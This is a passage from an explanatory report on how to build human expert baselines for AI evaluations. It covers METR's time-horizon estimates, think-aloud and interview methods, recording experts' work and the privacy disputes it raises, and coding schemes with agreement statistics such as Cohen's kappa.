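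Recent trends are more vulnerable because they depend on a narrower range of tasks. If the same twofold error built up between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, γ would be 1.25 over that range and the recorded doubling time would be 20% too short. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) accepts that systematic errors in the long tasks' times could have distorted its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

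### Attempts that end in failure

METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates task lengths. In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 at the very short tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds. Critics object that if half the people who try a task fail, the successful times understate how long the task takes.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two stop after 8 hours without finishing. The median of the successful times is 3 hours, but this leaves out 16 hours of unsuccessful work.

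Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as how long patients live after treatment, can include the unfinished attempts. It treats each of them as evidence that the task takes that person more than 8 hours. The simplest version, the exponential model, assumes that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each further hour. It estimates that rate by dividing the number of finishes by the total hours worked:

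$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{3}{2+3+4+8+8} = 0.12 \text{ per hour}$$

$$\text{median} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.12} \approx 5.8 \text{ hours}$$

| Method | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes, as METR calculates it | 2.9 hours |
| Median of the three successes | 3 hours |
| Median of all five, with the unfinished attempts ranked last | 4 hours |
| Median from the exponential model | 5.8 hours |

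The 4-hour figure assumes only that the two people who stopped would have needed more than 4 hours. The 5.8-hour figure depends on the doubtful assumption of a constant rate. That assumption implies that about a fifth of people would finish within two hours, which is unlikely if the task has many unavoidable steps. People also differ, and some of those still working at 8 hours may never finish.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with models' failures. If each task has its own constant failure rate, pooling data across tasks can make the rate appear to fall as work continues. Similarly, if each person has their own constant rate of finishing, a group's finishing rate can fall simply because the fastest people finish and leave.

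In its January note, METR says it excluded failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledges that survival analysis would lengthen its estimated task times. The strength of this defence depends on what those reasons were. For example, someone who stops because the working day is over has still shown that the task takes them longer than the time they spent on it.

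An unfinished attempt gives much less evidence about how long a task takes if a broken server kept the person from working for part of it. If one of the two unfinished attempts above consisted of one hour of work and seven hours of waiting for a repair, only the hour of work should count. The total would fall from 25 hours to 18, and the exponential median would fall to 4.2 hours. Evaluators should therefore record why each attempt ended and how long the person was able to work.

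ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in November in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Leaving out failed attempts therefore seems to understate how long a task models can manage, while making little difference to the estimated speed of progress.

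The reanalysis also accounted for uncertainty in the human times. An earlier reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had treated those times as exact and warned that this made its intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

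ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. The data needed to check this are not public, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for them.

METR defends its other choices mainly by citing cost and consistency. Building tasks and timing people were both very expensive, so it did only enough to get a sufficiently robust trend. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would have raised the average times by about 25%, and faster engineers would have lowered them. METR thinks applying one convention throughout mattered most, which makes sense if the main result is a growth rate. This defence is weaker when someone quotes a single model's horizon as though it were precise.

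### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Even accurate human times may not show how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, then fitted a curve in which difficulty could rise at varying rates with human time but never fall. Their two statistical models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 of their measures. The difference was greatest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty barely rises over much of that range.

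Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. In March, METR (2026) had thought it relatively unlikely that letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes humans would change the horizons this much.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. The rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore rank systems well and show roughly how far apart they are, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

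Human time is a less useful baseline for some other kinds of work because it would make some of the tasks that are hardest for agents look trivial. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer tasks and compares how hard each task is for people and for agents. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76.3% were also difficult for agents, but so were 44.4% of those rated easy. Short, routine tasks were still hard when the agent had to react to the screen at the right moment or check what it was seeing.

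### What a report should disclose

Readers can allow for a mismatch only if they know about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the experts, report statistics on their performance, describe how the human test differed from the AI test, and explain how they elicited the experts' performance. For *ABC-Bench*, the explanation of elicitation would cover the five-hour limit, the pay and the lack of feedback between tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another point of comparison.

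The standard calls for matching details about the model, including its exact version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and any safety measures active during the test. Safety measures can greatly change the comparison. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models refused every request, and the researchers excluded all refusals from the scores. Excluding refusals is sensible for a claim about what a model could do without its safeguards, but it would overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model.

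*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets rules for reporting tests but not for running them, so a developer could follow it and still publish an unfair comparison. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

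## Recording experts at work and interviewing them afterwards

A process baseline needs a record of what experts noticed, considered and did. Researchers can ask experts to talk while they work, log what happens on their computers, or interview them afterwards. Talking while working reveals experts' intentions but leaves out whatever they do without thinking. Logs show what experts did but not why, and interviews depend on what experts remember.

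### Thinking aloud

A think-aloud session starts with an easy warm-up problem unrelated to the task, such as multiplying 24 by 36 or counting the windows in a childhood home from memory. Most people find it strange to talk to themselves and at first explain things to the researcher. The warm-up continues until they are mostly voicing their thoughts instead of explaining them.

The researcher then gives an instruction such as "Say out loud whatever goes through your mind while you work. You don't need to explain it or speak in full sentences." The researcher sits out of sight and says as little as possible. If the expert is silent for about 20 seconds, the researcher says "Please keep talking." Asking "What are you doing now?" is riskier because it invites the expert to compose a description for a listener, and asking "Why did you do that?" is worse.

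Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated most of this procedure in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people recruited online to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Everyone solved two easy practice problems before the ten real ones. Every 20 seconds, software checked how much each participant had been speaking and asked quiet ones to say more. After each problem, participants rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who gave 3 or less out of 5 got another reminder.

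Even so, the researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, almost a fifth, because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the problem. Paid experts with a researcher in the room would probably talk more, but evaluators should still expect to lose some sessions.

### Why asking for reasons changes the work

The advice against asking "why" comes from a theory about what speaking requires. Ericsson and Simon proposed that people who think aloud report what is in their short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to at that moment. They distinguished three levels of verbalisation:

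- **Level 1:** The thought is already in words, and the person only has to say it. Someone adding up a bill might say "seven, carry one".
- **Level 2:** The thought is in another form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words, as when counting remembered windows. This takes time but brings in no new information, so it should slow people down without changing how they reach the answer.
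- **Level 3:** The person has to explain their thoughts or report a particular kind of information. They may have to search for reasons they weren't attending to, and what they find can change what they do next.

In the full-disk example, an engineer at level 1 might say "backups, old ones, huge". If the researcher then asks why the files are safe to delete, the engineer may realise they don't know and look up who owns them. The recording would then show a careful check that the engineer made only because the researcher asked.

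In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the theory with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (*r* = −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. All forms of reporting tended to make people slower.

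Asking experts to explain themselves as they work can make them more careful than usual and so set the baseline too high. A model compared with them would then look worse than it should.

Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is close to zero. In some experiments, it changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared their participants with 60 people who solved some of the same problems silently. The silent group found the answer 53% of the time and the think-aloud group 49%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). The think-aloud group took longer on average (125 seconds against 118), so evaluators should take their timings from silent sessions.

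The same problems were hard for both groups, which Wurgaft and colleagues take as a sign that talking did not change the underlying reasoning. This is fairly weak evidence, because people could use different methods and still struggle with the same problems. With only ten experts, an evaluator would have almost no chance of detecting a four-point difference in accuracy.

### What software and cameras can record

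Software can record some of what people leave unsaid, without interrupting them. In the full-disk example, the usual recordings would add the following.

| Recording | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | The exact lookup, deletion or disk extension, and when it happened | Options the engineer considered but didn't try |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | A deletion command that the engineer typed and then erased | What was on the screen at the time |
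| Screen video | The file details and warnings in front of the engineer | Whether the engineer read them |
| Eye tracking | How long the engineer looked at the owner's name | What the engineer concluded from it |

Suppose an engineer types a command to delete some backups, pauses for 40 seconds, then erases the command and looks up who owns the backups. The command log contains only the lookup, so someone reading it wouldn't know that the engineer had considered deleting anything. A keystroke recording would show the change of mind but not the reason for it. The engineer may have noticed a recent date on one of the files or remembered an earlier accident.

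Evaluators can use command logs to compare people and models directly, because a model working through a terminal leaves a log too. Eye tracking has no counterpart for models, because the text a command returns goes straight into the model's input. It is also laborious, since the researcher has to calibrate the tracker for each person. Even then, people can look at a line of text without taking it in.

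Video is hard to compare until somebody has labelled it. METR labelled screen recordings from a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years, and they usually recorded their screens as they worked. METR paid them $150 an hour and used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each task.

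The researchers labelled 128 recordings by hand. These came to 143 hours of video, or 29% of the time the developers spent on the tasks. To within about ten seconds, the labels show when a developer was doing each of eight things:

- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- managing files and the working environment
- prompting an AI system
- waiting for its output
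- reviewing that output
- idling or doing something else.

The researchers divided these activities into 27 finer categories. They then excluded tasks on which they found cheating, recordings that were broken for more than a tenth of their length, and tasks where the developer's reported time differed from the recorded time by more than a fifth. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours. Evaluators should therefore plan to record much more video than they need.

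When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They also spent somewhat more time with no activity on the screen, when they may have been thinking or taking a break. These labels suit a study of how people spend their time, but a process baseline would need finer ones. "Reading or searching for information" would cover both an engineer checking who owns the backups and one looking up how to delete them.

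The trial also shows that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, though they could apparently report the length of a task fairly well. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use it. The 19% comes from their own reports of how long each task took, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other measures. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones.

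### The Critical Decision Method

Researchers can use the Critical Decision Method to interview people afterwards about important decisions that nobody recorded. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, Klein and two colleagues developed the method in a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes its use with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, structural engineers and computer programmers, among others.

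The interviewer takes the expert through one real incident several times, and each pass, or sweep, goes into more detail. The topics are fixed, but the interviewer can reword the questions and follow up on answers.

In the first sweep, the interviewer selects an incident and gets the story. The method grew out of the critical incident technique. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends choosing incidents that were rare, risky or especially challenging, and interviewing the person who made the main decisions. That person describes what happened from beginning to end. In the server case, the interviewer would talk to the engineer who fixed the disk rather than their manager, and would let the engineer finish before asking about details.

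In the second sweep, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline and check it for gaps. For Solver B, who looked up the owner before acting, it might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | An alert reports that the disk is 96% full and the database is rejecting new data |
| 02:14 | The engineer lists the largest directories and finds the backups |
| 02:17 | The engineer looks up who owns them |
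| 02:22 | The engineer learns that another team does, and begins to extend the disk |
| 02:30 | The database accepts new data again |

The interviewer then marks the decision points, the moments when a competent person could reasonably have done something else. At 02:17, the engineer could have deleted the backups or extended the disk without asking about them. At 02:22, the engineer could have woken someone on the other team and asked them to clear some space.

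In the third sweep, the interviewer goes through each decision point and asks what the engineer could see, what they knew, what they were trying to achieve and which options they considered. *Interview guide*, a one-page list of topics for this kind of interview, includes the person's earlier experience, how they expected events to develop, and whether each task came from standing directions, an explicit order or their own initiative.

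Solver B might say that the directory's name suggested old files, but one of the files was only a day old. B had also once seen a colleague delete a shared folder by mistake. If the interviewer asks where B got the idea of looking up the owner, B might answer that it is a habit and that no policy requires it. A process baseline should capture unwritten standards like this one.

In the final sweep, the interviewer asks what-if questions. For example, what would B have done if the disk couldn't be extended? Would B have deleted the files if they had all been three years old, or if the owner hadn't answered for an hour? The interviewer might also ask what a new employee would probably have done, since the answer can reveal mistakes that B has learned to avoid.

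What-if questions let evaluators explore more situations than they could stage, but the answers are only predictions. An engineer in a comfortable interview who has noticed that the interviewer cares about ownership may describe more patience than they would show when working at two in the morning. Evaluators can test some of these answers by changing the task and giving it to other engineers.

Memorable incidents are also unrepresentative of experts' usual work. Interviews about unusual emergencies can't show how often engineers check file ownership on an ordinary day. An evaluator can avoid this by recording every expert doing the same task and interviewing them immediately afterwards, even if nothing dramatic happened.

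### What experts leave out or get wrong

The main objection to asking experts about their thinking is that they may not know how they think. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When people explain a choice, they often give whatever reason seems plausible.

In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

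Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. People could reach both by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. When they were stuck, the experimenter set a cord swinging as if by accident, and they usually found this solution within 45 seconds. Most never mentioned the hint when they explained how they had thought of the solution.

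Experts may also leave out steps when they explain their work, because practice makes those steps automatic. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps based on detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the three left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the points of clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions.

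Clark, Pugh and colleagues also found large gaps when surgeons described from memory how to insert a shunt into an artery in the leg (*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, 2012).

The exact percentages in Sullivan and colleagues' study deserve little weight because only three surgeons took part and the list contained five decisions. A surgeon may also have left out a step because they do the operation differently, rather than because they forgot to mention it. Still, the large gaps are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how experts make decisions.

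Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson by separating reports of what people are attending to from explanations of what caused their behaviour. The shoppers had no reason to attend to the position of the stockings, so they remembered nothing about it and could only guess when later asked for a cause. Someone who thinks aloud only has to say what is in their short-term memory, without naming causes, and a researcher can check many such statements against what the person does next.

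This is a good defence of think-aloud protocols, but even on this account they are incomplete. A step that an expert performs automatically may never enter short-term memory, in which case the expert won't mention it. An engineer with years of practice might check a file's owner without thinking about it. If so, the best engineers could say less about safe practice than average ones do, and a baseline built only from what experts say would miss some of their best habits.

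Interviews are harder to defend because they depend on memory and interviewers often ask for reasons. Even after short laboratory tasks, people have forgotten much of their thinking or invented much of what they reported about it. In the Critical Decision Method, the interviewer reduces this risk by asking about one event, starting with what the expert saw and then asking why they acted. The expert can still give a tidy account of a decision they barely noticed making.

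### Combining the methods

Each method can supply part of what another leaves out. When the interviewers in Sullivan and colleagues' study moved from letting surgeons talk freely to asking structured questions, the surgeons described 66% of the steps, up from 44%. A recording of the operation would have captured many of the actions they still left out, but not the reasons for them.

The order of the methods matters, because questions about reasons can change what people do. For the full-disk task, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

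1. The engineer works on the task while thinking aloud, and software records the screen, keystrokes and commands. The researcher gives only neutral prompts.
2. Immediately afterwards, the engineer watches the recording and says what they were looking at and thinking about at each point.
3. The interviewer goes through the decision points and asks about information, goals and options.
4. What-if questions come last, so that they can't colour the earlier answers.

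Some engineers should do the task silently, with only the software recording. If most of the engineers who thought aloud looked up the owner but few of the silent ones did, the talking probably affected the result. With a small group, only a very large difference would show up.

Experts who watch a recording of their work can correct their memory of it. An engineer who says "I checked who owned the files straight away" can see that they spent three minutes on something else first. But experts may also invent reasons for their choices while watching, so the researcher should label what the engineer said during the work separately from what they said afterwards.

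Two methods can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for decision points:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of decision points that each method finds, $m$ is the number that both find, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. Suppose the think-aloud session reveals 12 decision points, the interview reveals 10, and 8 appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two methods found 14 different decision points between them, so they probably missed about one.

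This estimate assumes that a decision missed by one method is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. But the think-aloud session and the interview often both miss an automatic decision, which makes the true total higher than the formula suggests. Comparing methods that fail for different reasons, such as an interview and a command log, works better, although a log can reveal only decisions that led to a command.

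### Consent and privacy

A recording detailed enough to show how someone makes decisions will also contain much that is unrelated to the task. A keystroke log captures passwords even when the screen hides them. Screen video can include messages from colleagues and customers who never agreed to take part.

Meta ran into these problems in April 2026, when it told staff that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen images on US employees' computers, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, but an expert baseline could use the same kinds of recording. A spokesperson said that Meta would not use the data to assess performance and that safeguards protected sensitive content, but did not explain what the safeguards excluded.

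Employees initially had no way to opt out. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month, it suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta has said participation would be optional if the programme returned.

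Letting engineers pause the recording protects people's privacy but leaves gaps in the baseline. Engineers would be most likely to pause while handling passwords or customer records, which is also when safe practice matters most. An evaluator could instead give them a copy of the server with invented data and temporary passwords, and record everything. But engineers may be less careful when they know nothing real is at stake.

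Freelancers raise similar issues. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Scale AI owns Outlier, a platform where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts, rank answers and do other work to train AI. noyb filed the complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

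noyb makes three main allegations, which Rijo (2026) sets out in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. It alleges that Outlier tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, puts them through repeated biometric identity checks, and failed to answer their requests for their own data. In the French complaint, it says that one tool logged cursor activity and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026).

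Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". As EconoTimes reports in *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the company said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also described a separate, optional tool that records time and screen activity on some projects and that contributors switch on themselves. noyb's announcement of the complaints gave no date for a decision by regulators.

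Whatever the regulators decide, a general notice is a poor basis for recording experts. Someone who depends on a platform or an employer for income may feel unable to refuse. Evaluators can make consent more meaningful by recruiting people for a specific study, as METR did, and by paying them for the time they have worked even if they withdraw. Evaluators should also state exactly what the software records, who can see it and when they will delete it.

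Letting experts start the recording themselves and remove private material before handing it over would also help. The evaluator should log the length of each removed section and the general reason for removing it, so that the gap isn't mistaken for inactivity. People who refuse to take part may also work differently from those who agree. For example, engineers who are especially careful with other people's data may be among the first to decline, and the baseline would then make the profession look less careful than it is.

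## Turning a recording into coded steps

A session on the full-disk problem produces a transcript, a command log and perhaps an interview. To count how often experts check before deleting something, an evaluator has to divide this material into steps and label each one. The labels and the rules for applying them form a coding scheme, and the person or program that applies it is a coder.

Six labels are enough for the server case:

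- **Read:** take in the alert or the instructions.
- **Inspect:** look at the system to find out what is there.
- **Hypothesise:** suggest something that may be true.
- **Check:** test an assumption before acting on it.
- **Act:** change the system.
- **Verify:** test whether a change worked.

Suppose that two coders independently label part of Solver B's session, with the speech and the commands merged in order of time.

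| Time | What the engineer says or does | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | "Ninety-six per cent, and it's rejecting data." | Read | Read |
| 02:14 | Lists the largest directories | Inspect | Inspect |
| 02:16 | "Backups. Old ones, probably." | Hypothesise | Inspect |
| 02:17 | Looks up who owns the files | Check | Check |
| 02:22 | "Not ours. I'll extend the disk instead." | Check | Act |
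| 02:22 | Extends the disk | Act | Act |
| 02:30 | Writes a test record to the database | Verify | Verify |

Both disagreements come from segments that contain two things. In one, "Backups" is an observation and "old ones, probably" is a guess, so splitting the segment settles the dispute. In the other, "Not ours" is the result of the check, and "I'll extend the disk instead" announces a decision, for which the scheme has no label. The coders could agree to count an announcement and the command that carries it out as one act, and record the reasons for the decision separately.

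### Where to cut

Long segments hide steps. If one segment ran from 02:14 to 02:22, a coder would probably label it "inspect", and the ownership lookup would go unrecorded. Using short segments instead distorts the counts, because a model that writes five sentences about one lookup would be credited with five checks. Coders can avoid this overcounting by merging neighbouring segments that belong to the same step before they count.

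In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland describe a related problem in labelling reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its full trace. The model sometimes planned how to verify an answer, so a sentence could be both planning and part of a verification. They therefore labelled each paragraph as general work, exploration or verification, and gave each sentence within it one of seven finer labels.

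In the server case, each command in the log can be one segment. Speech is harder to divide because people don't speak in punctuated sentences, and the transcription software adds the full stops. One person should divide the transcript into segments before anyone assigns labels, and a second person should independently divide a sample of it. The usual agreement statistics assume both coders labelled the same segments, so they don't measure disagreement about where segments begin and end.

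### Labels from theory or from the data

The Maryland group took its seven sentence labels from Alan Schoenfeld's episode theory of 1985, which he based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar maths problems. The original episodes are read, analyse, plan, implement, explore and verify. A later addition, monitor, covers remarks such as "hold on". The group rejected Bloom's taxonomy because it classifies educational objectives, and found George Pólya's four phases of problem-solving too broad.

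Labels from a theory make it easier to compare a study with earlier ones, but they still need testing on real transcripts. In one study, two of the researchers each coded five responses with a draft guidebook and then revised its definitions and examples. Three trained annotators coded the rest, for a total of 38 problems, 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

Even the revised guidebook is inconsistent in places. Li, Zhang and colleagues tell coders to label calculations "implement", but in their list of easily misjudged sentences, they label a calculation of a line's slope "analyse". Two careful coders could therefore label such a sentence differently while both following the guidebook.

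Labels drawn from the data fit that data better, which is a problem if the data comes only from experts or only from models. A scheme built from model traces might include a category for "Wait" but none for an expert silently glancing at a file's date. It is safer to start with labels based on a theory, try them on transcripts from both experts and models, and finalize the scheme before coding new transcripts.

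The number of labels should depend on the question. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* applies 28 elements from cognitive science to human and model traces, which gives a detailed picture but requires many fine distinctions. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists recurring errors that language models make when labeling text, including difficulty telling categories apart as the number of categories grows. The server scheme needs few labels, but it needs separate ones for "check" and "verify". With only "verify", an evaluator couldn't distinguish an engineer who looked up the owner before acting from one who only tested the database afterwards.

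### How far the coders agree

Two coders who use the same label often will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two coders label 50 segments as either "check" or "other":

| | Coder 2: check | Coder 2: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: check** | 15 | 5 |
| **Coder 1: other** | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each coder uses "check" for 40% of segments and "other" for 60%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the segments, which is the chance agreement $p_e$. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

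$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With a kappa of 0.58, the evaluator could report that roughly two-fifths of the segments were checks, since each coder counted 20. The labels are too unreliable to support a claim about any particular segment, because when one coder marks a check, the other agrees only three times in four.

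The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.81. That interval assumes the segments are independent, but segments from one session aren't. The coders should discuss the ten disputed segments, tighten the definitions and try again on new material before coding the whole set.

Kappa can also miss a systematic difference between coders. If all ten disagreements were segments that only Coder 1 called checks, Coder 1 would count 25 checks and Coder 2 only 15, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.60. Evaluators should therefore publish each coder's totals alongside kappa.

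Coders who discuss their disagreements should keep their original labels and calculate agreement from those, because agreement after discussion partly reflects who is more persuasive. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually thorough version of this process in *ENGTRACE*, where fifteen experts, three from each of five branches of engineering, labelled 300 solutions that five language models had written to 60 problems.

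The experts marked each step as correct, correct by another route, incorrect or not a claim. They also judged the final answer and whether the solution reached each milestone, an intermediate quantity in the reference solution. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, was 0.781 for steps, 0.880 for milestones and 0.966 for final answers. That order makes sense, because an expert can compare an answer with a known value but has to follow the argument to judge a step. In the server case, coders will probably also agree more about whether the engineer deleted something than about whether a remark was a hypothesis.

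The experts gave written reasons for their 1,042 "incorrect" step labels. Each expert also labelled seven solutions a second time without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of 0.828. Agreement between experts was not much lower, at 0.781, so part of their disagreement over steps may come from inconsistency in each expert's own labelling. Finally, the experts rejudged the 255 steps they had disagreed on, without seeing the earlier labels.

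Agreement scores need extra care when a label is rare. When Gull and colleagues asked experts to approve the templates that generate their problems, the experts nearly always voted yes. Kappa was only 0.589, because two people who almost always say yes will usually agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.914. If deletions or checks are rare in the server sessions, the same gap could appear, and readers would need the raw counts to interpret either number.

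### From labels to a sequence or a graph

Once the labels are settled, the evaluator can put them in order. Solver B's sequence is read, inspect, hypothesise, check, act, verify. Solver A's is the same without the check.

A transition table summarises many sequences by showing how often each label follows itself and each of the others. In the Maryland traces, an "implement" sentence, which carries out a step, followed 40% of planning sentences and 63% of "implement" sentences. The 63% partly reflects how many sentences the model uses to describe a calculation, so cutting the text into longer segments would lower it.

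A graph suits work in which people try something, give up and return to an earlier position. Wurgaft and colleagues used graphs to code their Game of 24 recordings, which contained 4,947 spoken attempts from 541 people after exclusions. Each node is the set of numbers a player has left, and each edge is an operation. For example, a player who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5 and says "three times four is twelve" moves to a node with 2, 5 and 12. If a player works backwards from 24 by asking "Can I make 12?", the graph records a subgoal.

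Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a short program that built the graph. Other software looked for impossible steps, such as a wrong sum or a number the player no longer had, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand so that they could compare the language models with people. Kappa doesn't suit this comparison, because the coders build whole graphs instead of labelling fixed segments. The researchers used graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, and divided it by the graphs' size:

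$$d = \frac{\text{changes needed}}{\max(|V_1|,|V_2|)+\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

Here |V| is the number of nodes in a graph and |E| is the number of edges. Suppose one coder records Solver B's session as a chain of all six steps, and another leaves out "hypothesise". Turning the longer chain into the shorter one takes 4 changes, because we delete a node and its two edges and add an edge to close the gap. The larger graph has 6 nodes and 5 edges, so the distance is 4/11, or 0.36. Leaving out "check" would also give 0.36, although that omission would make Solver B look like Solver A. An evaluator who cares mainly about checks should measure agreement on them separately.

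All seven language models in the Game of 24 study agreed with the two researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped a good deal. But coding every attempt by hand would have taken 816 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took under two hours and cost $74.

This saving matters less for a small expert baseline. The researchers spent about ten minutes coding each attempt, which lasted about two minutes. At that rate, one coder would need roughly 95 hours to code ten two-hour server sessions, which is a lot of work but possible.

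The choice of coder also affected one of the findings. In Claude's graphs, players who set one subgoal solved the problem 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those who set none. This pattern was weaker or not significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick did the coding. Those two models made many more errors, so Claude's result may well be right, but a study that used only one of them might have missed the effect.

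The graphs also leave out some of what people said. One player remarked that there had to be "some multiplication" in the answer, and no node or edge can represent that.

### Handing the labelling to a language model

The Maryland work grew into a much larger study called ThinkARM. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) dropped the paragraph labels to make the scheme easier to apply at scale, and added an eighth sentence label, "answer", for sentences that state a solution. GPT-5 then labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models had written while solving 100 problems. It received the guidebook, the problem and the earlier sentences with their labels, and had to justify each label it chose.

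A good guidebook helps a model label sentences as a human would. In the first study, GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 59.5% of sentences without the guidebook, 67.6% with it, and 68.1% when examples were added. The paper also reports 80.5% (a kappa of 0.764) for the same set-up on a 30% subset of the data but doesn't explain the difference, so I would not rely on the higher figure.

ThinkARM's authors chose GPT-5 after comparing four models with human labels on nine of the problems. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same kappa, but they differed widely in how many sentences they labelled "verify":

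| Coder | Kappa with the human labels | Sentences labelled "verify" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 1,148 |
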